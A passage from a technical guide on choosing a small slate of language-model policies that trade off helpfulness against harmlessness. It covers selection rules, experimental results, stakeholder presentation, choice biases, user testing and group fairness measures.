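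The guarantee is very loose. For two scores, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the bound is 188 policies. If the scores run from 0 to 1 and there is no drift penalty, these policies guarantee each person 60% of the best value, minus up to 0.08. In our example, C alone does that well. It gives everybody 0.5, while the best value is never above 0.9, and 60% of 0.9 minus 0.08 is 0.46. The theorem shows that the slate needn't grow with the number of users, but the experiments are a much better guide to how long it should be.

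### What the PALM experiments found

The task closest to ours used helpfulness and harmlessness scores on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Kim and colleagues drew 100 random weightings to stand for users, and measured the largest loss as a share of the best value:

| Policies on the slate | PALM | Evenly spaced weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0% | 13.7% | 68.3% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 8.9% | 62.4% |
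| 4 | 1.3% | 5.7% | 54.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.9% | 47.3% |

The largest loss was 1.3% with four PALM policies and 5.7% with four evenly spaced ones. Five evenly spaced policies did worse than four, which is possible because the five weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) don't include all of the four (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1).

Two of the five evenly spaced policies were never the best choice for any simulated user. They are almost certainly the ones at weights 0.25 and 0.75, because the other three weights form the evenly spaced slate of three, and both slates have the same largest relative loss and the same spread of use across users. A provider who reviewed and served all five would have put two-fifths of the effort into policies that no simulated user needed.

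Evenly spaced weights can still produce good candidates. PALM chose its four policies from 25, whereas the evenly spaced slate used four weights with no selection. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues started from 25 evenly spaced weights and pruned them in the same way as PALM. The largest loss was then 1.5%, close to PALM's 1.3%, although the two slates may have had different lengths. With 17 starting weights, the largest loss was 3.5% for even spacing and 2.0% for PALM. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from scoring a larger pool and selecting from it, which a developer can do with any of the rules in this section.

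The table's results for PALM are also somewhat favorable, because Kim and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result for each slate length. Across all the settings that gave four policies, the largest loss ranged from 1.3% to 3.7%, which is still below 5.7%.

A more serious limitation is that they approximated each policy by blending the outputs of two specialists, instead of training a separate seven-billion-parameter model for each weight. They scored the results on 200 prompts, without the drift penalty. Fully trained policies might be spaced differently along the front. They did train every policy in a smaller test, where a three-billion-parameter model solved maths problems and its answers were scored for helpfulness and brevity. In that test, three PALM policies had a largest loss of 1.9%, against 13.6% for evenly spaced weights. This suggests that PALM's advantage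 isn't an artefact of blending, although brevity is a very different goal from harmlessness.

All the users in these experiments were random weightings rather than people, and this matters for the choice of slate. With a small tolerance, pruning would reduce our five policies to A and E, because one of these two is best under every weighted sum. A committee that wanted a harmlessness of at least 0.4 would then have only A, with a helpfulness of 0.1, although C also meets the requirement and has a helpfulness of 0.5. For the same reason, PALM would never select a policy from a part of the front that curves inwards. Hayes and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that hypervolume rewards such policies even when everyone's preferences are weighted sums and nobody would choose them.

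### Matching the rule to what the developer knows

If the developer has a representative survey of people's preferences and different people can use different policies, expected utility is the natural choice. When the survey records minimum scores, expected utility amounts to the weighted hypervolume described earlier.

Often the developer knows only the range of plausible preferences. If people judge policies by a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, the largest utility loss over that range is a good measure, and the developer can apply PALM's pruning step to any existing pool. Adding at least one moderate policy by hand is sensible, in case some people have minimum requirements instead. If people worry more about serious weaknesses than about totals, R2 with a restricted range of weights fits better.

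When a developer knows almost nothing about preferences, the advantage of directed coverage is that its value is easy to explain. The developer can tell a committee that for every policy left out, some policy on the slate is at most 0.05 worse on either score. This is true whatever the committee's preferences are, but 0.05 has to mean about the same on both scales. Hypervolume needs a defensible reference point, but it is a reasonable alternative if the two scales are hard to compare, or if the pool is still changing and the developer wants a rule that never drops a policy because that policy improved.

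Uniformity suits an early meeting where people want to learn what kinds of policy are possible, because it shows them clear contrasts. It is less suitable for the final choice because it ignores how good the policies are.

When none of these descriptions clearly fits, the developer can compute the best slate under two or three of the rules. A policy that appears on every slate is a safe choice. Where the slates differ, the developer can ask the stakeholders a concrete question, such as whether anyone would seriously consider a policy as cautious as A.

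## Showing the slate to stakeholders and testing it

An algorithm can pick a slate from two scores per policy, but people choosing from that slate also need to see how certain the scores are, how the policies answer the same prompts, which kinds of request the policies handle differently, and what the developer left out.

A chart can show every candidate as a grey dot and the slate in colour, with error bars so that nobody relies on a gap that new prompts might reverse. The developer should also explain which prompts each score comes from. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) measures helpfulness on 129 prompts that are unlikely to lead to harm, and harmlessness on prompts written to provoke bad answers. It uses separate prompts because a safety-trained model might otherwise get an unreasonably high helpfulness score.

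Next to the chart, people should be able to read every policy's response to the same prompts, because some failures are obvious from the text. Gu and colleagues print examples in which models trained with competing methods repeat phrases or give extremely short replies.

The choice of examples affects what people learn about a policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, asked people to work out how a program behaves from samples of its behaviour, and found that the way people generalize varies with context. Someone who sees a policy refuse a question about hunting might conclude that it refuses anything about weapons, or anything about animals. Showing stakeholders responses to a random sample of prompts from each kind of request is safer than showing them a few striking cases.

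The developer can state the most that anyone would lose on either score by choosing from the slate instead of from the candidates left off it. For the slate with B, C and D, this is 0.2. People should also be free to ask about any grey dot.

### When equal scores hide different behaviour

Suppose the test has 300 prompts, 100 of each kind, and two policies answer these numbers of them:

| Kind of request | Policy P | Policy Q |
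|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 90 | 20 |
| Computer security | 20 | 90 |
| Hunting | 70 | 70 |
| All | 180 | 180 |

If their two average scores are also equal, P and Q are the same point on the chart, even though a nurse would want P and a network administrator would want Q. Hypervolume selection keeps at most one of them because the second adds no area. The developer therefore has to look for such pairs in the whole pool before selecting.

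*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for simulated robots. The method records 50 runs of each policy, trains a network to summarize each run in three numbers, and averages these numbers for each policy. It then flags neighbouring policies that are close in score but far apart in behaviour. For a hopping robot with 160 policies, scores were a good guide overall, reaching about 0.95 out of 1 on two measures of whether neighbours in score are also neighbours in behaviour. Yet in one flagged pair, one policy lunged forward with large movements and the other stayed upright with small, smooth ones. For a running robot, the difference within the flagged pair was hard to see. The method can therefore help find pairs to inspect, but a person still has to judge whether the difference matters.

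With language models, a simpler measure is the share of prompts that exactly one of the two policies refuses. For P and Q, that share is at least 140 out of 300, or about 47%.

In *Navigating Trade-offs*, Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024) group policies by both scores and behaviour. In their main example, twelve policies drive a simulated car on a motorway. Three were fast and had similar scores, but two of these overtook flexibly while the third always kept a large distance from the car in front. The groupings by score and by behaviour mostly agreed no better than chance. Osika and colleagues suggest showing non-technical decision makers one typical policy from each group. This is a promising way to shorten a list, but the researchers reached their conclusions by watching videos of the driving themselves and did not test the groups on decision makers.

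### How people choose from a set of trade-offs

The best evidence from human studies concerns a different kind of model, one that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In *Keeping Designers in the Loop*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2019) built such models and let people explore the trade-offs. They analysed answers from 286 online workers; 179 used one of two interfaces and 107 used none.

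People who used an interface answered more questions about the trade-offs correctly (55.8% with a graphical display and 65.6% with plain text) than people without one (36.7%), but the three groups rated their own understanding about equally. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a similar mismatch between performance and ratings in a study of 20 people. Better summaries of how a team of programs behaves helped them answer questions correctly, but they rated these summaries higher only for completeness. A developer should therefore check understanding with questions that have right answers, such as "Which of these policies refuses more questions about medicines?"

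The 179 people who used an interface also chose a model. On the trade-off between wrongly predicting that a defendant would reoffend and wrongly predicting that they would not, 29.4% picked the middle model, which also made the fewest total errors. On the trade-off between total errors and unequal errors across groups, 21.8% picked the model with the least inequality and 16.8% picked the one with the fewest errors. These models are the two ends of that trade-off, so if people chose the same way between helpfulness and harmlessness, a slate of B, C and D would leave out the first choice of almost two in five.

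The participants in Yu and colleagues' study could move through the whole range of models, so the study doesn't show how well a short slate would have served them. *Solution Subset Selection for Final Decision Making in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* calculates how much a decision maker can expect to lose by seeing only a subset of the candidates. This expected loss equals an existing measure called IGD+, the average distance by which the nearest selected candidate falls short of each candidate in the full set. The calculation treats every candidate as equally likely to be the favourite, but the choices in Yu and colleagues' study were far from even.

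It is doubtful that long lists make people unhappy with their choice. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants and found that the average effect of having more options was virtually zero, though results varied widely between studies. The time it takes to review each policy is a stronger argument for a short slate.

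### How the options shown change the choice

People tend to favour the middle option in a set, which researchers call the compromise effect. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) finds, across 142 experimental observations, that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. The strength of the effect varies by up to three times the average depending on the study's design. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), an earlier analysis of 83 comparisons from 13 studies, finds that adding an option raises the share of the one that becomes the middle. The distance between the middle option and the extremes made no clear difference.

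*Attribute commensurability and context effects in preferential choice* (Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood, 2024) simulates this effect with options that happen to have the same values as four of our policies. People choose between B (0.3, 0.7) and D (0.7, 0.3), with either A (0.1, 0.9) or E (0.9, 0.1) added as a third option. Adding A makes B the middle option and should draw people from D to B, while adding E should do the reverse.

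The selection rule can therefore influence the decision even when it leaves people's favourite on the slate. In the earlier example, squaring the harmlessness scores made A, B and C the best slate, and taking square roots made it B, D and E. The middle policy on the first slate is B, which has a harmlessness of 0.7, and on the second it is D, which has 0.3. A committee that wanted "something moderate" could choose either one, depending on which slate it saw. On the slate with B, C and D, B looks like the cautious extreme because A isn't shown.

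The length of the slate also affects what people choose. Across nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* finds that people choose more extreme options from larger sets. A larger set usually has several options near each end, so each of them seems less extreme.

A second effect, the attraction effect, is that an option becomes more popular when someone adds another that is worse than it in every way. A hypervolume slate shouldn't contain a dominated policy, but a developer may add the current model for comparison. If that model scores (0.2, 0.6), B dominates it but C and D do not, so including it could win votes for B.

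Researchers disagree about how general the attraction effect is. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick and Baskin, 2014) reports that it usually disappears when people experience the options, for example by tasting a drink, or when a photo replaces one of the numbers. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), whose plan was fixed in advance, found a robust effect that varied in strength with the order of the options and with whether people saw numbers or graphs. These results are compatible, because the second study tested only numbers and graphs. Reading a policy's responses is closer to tasting the drink, so people should probably read responses and form a view before they see any scores.

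Putting both scores on one rating scale might also reduce attraction and compromise effects. In two experiments with 954 adults in total, Hayes, Holmes and Trueblood found robust effects of both kinds when the two qualities had different units, such as a laptop's processor speed and memory. The effects mostly disappeared when both qualities were rated on the same scale. They attribute this to people comparing the two qualities directly when the scale is shared. Such comparisons are reasonable for laptops, but a shared scale could suggest to a committee that a point of helpfulness makes up for a point of harmlessness. Randomizing the order of the policies and showing the current model separately don't carry this risk.

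### A test of faithfulness

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have selected language-model policies by hypervolume and then tested the slate with people. The closest work, by Alizadeh and colleagues and by Mukherjee and colleagues, did not ask anyone to choose a policy. A direct test would ask how much people lose by choosing from the slate instead of from all the candidates. It could work like this:

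1. Recruit people from every group that the decision affects.
2. Have each person compare candidates in pairs by reading responses to the same prompts, with the scores and the names of the policies hidden. Also ask which candidates they would accept.
3. Estimate each person's favourite among all the candidates and their favourite on each slate.
4. Where the two differ, let the person compare them again on new prompts.
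5. For each slate, report the average utility loss and the share of people without an acceptable policy.

People need to judge the responses because a test that inferred their favourites from the reward models' scores would repeat any errors in those scores instead of detecting them. Step 4 needs new prompts because the apparent favourite may have won partly by luck, which would exaggerate the loss.

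Step 2 can follow the user study in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021). People compared simulated driving policies in pairs and in random order, and the study reported the share who preferred one policy to the other in each pair. A faithfulness test must also keep each person's answers, because individual favourites can't be identified from these shares.

A person can find their favourite candidate without judging every pair. If they like policies more and more up to some point on the front and less and less after it, comparing two neighbours near the middle shows which half contains the favourite. Four such comparisons reduce eleven candidates to one. Neighbours can be hard to tell apart, so each comparison needs several prompts. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023)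 gives a method for any number of scores, in which the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than the number of scores. But it describes each person by a set of weights, which would misrepresent people who insist on a minimum score.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes the utility loss easier to understand by converting it into how often someone prefers their overall favourite to the best policy on the slate. No loss gives 50%, and a loss of 0.32 gives about 58%.

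These figures mean little without a comparison, so the developer should also compute them for an evenly spaced slate of the same length and for many random slates. This takes few extra participants, because the same answers can be used to score any slate. If the slate chosen by hypervolume does no better than the evenly spaced one, there is little reason to use hypervolume and have to justify its reference point to a committee.

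Suppose 300 people take part. For 12% of them, only the hypervolume slate includes an acceptable policy, and for 6%, only the evenly spaced slate does. The difference is 6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.4, so it is probably real. In a group of 30 people, the standard error would be 7.7 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Small groups therefore need more participants than their share of the population would give them.

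Results for each group are essential because a good average can hide a group that gets nothing. In this invented example, every member of a group accepts only one policy, and the last three columns show the share left without an acceptable one:

| Group | People | Accepts | B, C, D (hypervolume) | A, C, E (evenly spaced) | Average random slate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 50 | D | 0% | 100% | 40% |
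| Teachers | 30 | B | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Child-safety staff | 20 | A | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Everyone | 100 | | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The slate chosen by hypervolume has the best average, but it satisfies none of the child-safety staff. A slate of policies A, B and D would satisfy everyone and reduce the hypervolume only from 0.37 to 0.35.

Because of the compromise and attraction effects, people may not pick the policy that their earlier comparisons predict. The developer can check this by showing each of a group of new people one slate at random and asking them to choose a policy from it. If many of them choose the middle policy whichever slate they see, their choices depend more on the slate than on their preferences.

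### People who are affected but do not choose

Someone who asks a chatbot for help breaking into a network gains from a more helpful policy, while the network's owner bears the harm. In the reservoir example from the guide by Hayes and colleagues, farmers and shore residents can send representatives to a meeting. Finding representatives for everyone who might be scammed is harder. Even the reoffending study recruited online workers and criminal justice experts but did not seek out defendants, the people who would be detained by mistake.

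The usual measure of utility loss also doesn't work for bystanders, because it assumes that each person gets their own favourite from the slate. A bystander gets whatever other people choose. Suppose three policies give harmful answers to 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the test prompts. If only the first two are available and 30% of users choose the first, the average rate is 3.7%. Adding the third policy and drawing 20% of users to it from the second lowers the average only to 3.5%. Then removing the first policy and moving its users to the second lowers the average to 0.8%. Because a user who intends harm will pick the first policy if it is available, the average understates the danger.

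So for bystanders, the least harmless policy on the slate matters more than the most harmless one. One solution is to let people who represent bystanders, such as victim-support groups and security staff, set a minimum for harmlessness. The developer then builds the slate from policies that meet this minimum, and users choose from the slate.

### When the group disagrees

Sometimes a group has to settle on one policy even though its members want different things. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* uses a family of averages for this problem. If person $i$ gets utility $u_i$ from a policy, the average for $N$ people is

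$$M_p = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, people with low utility count for more. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the $N$th root of the product of the $N$ utilities. In the limit as $p \to -\infty$, only the worst-off person counts.

Suppose two members of a committee put a weight of 0.9 on harmlessness and a third puts 0.9 on helpfulness:

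| Policy | Utility for the first two | Utility for the third | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.18 | **0.61** | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.55 | **0.53** | 0.34 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Neither D nor E is best by any of the last three measures. The committee's choice therefore depends on how much it wants to protect the worst-off member, and a majority vote would give the first two members A. A portfolio of the kind in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* contains a nearly optimal policy for every $p$ up to 1, so the committee can see what each view of fairness would lead to. All of this relies on the strong assumption that utilities are comparable between people.

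If the provider can keep A, B and C in service, each member can use the one they prefer. This works for an assistant that people use for their own tasks, but a school that wants the same rules for every pupil still has to pick one policy.
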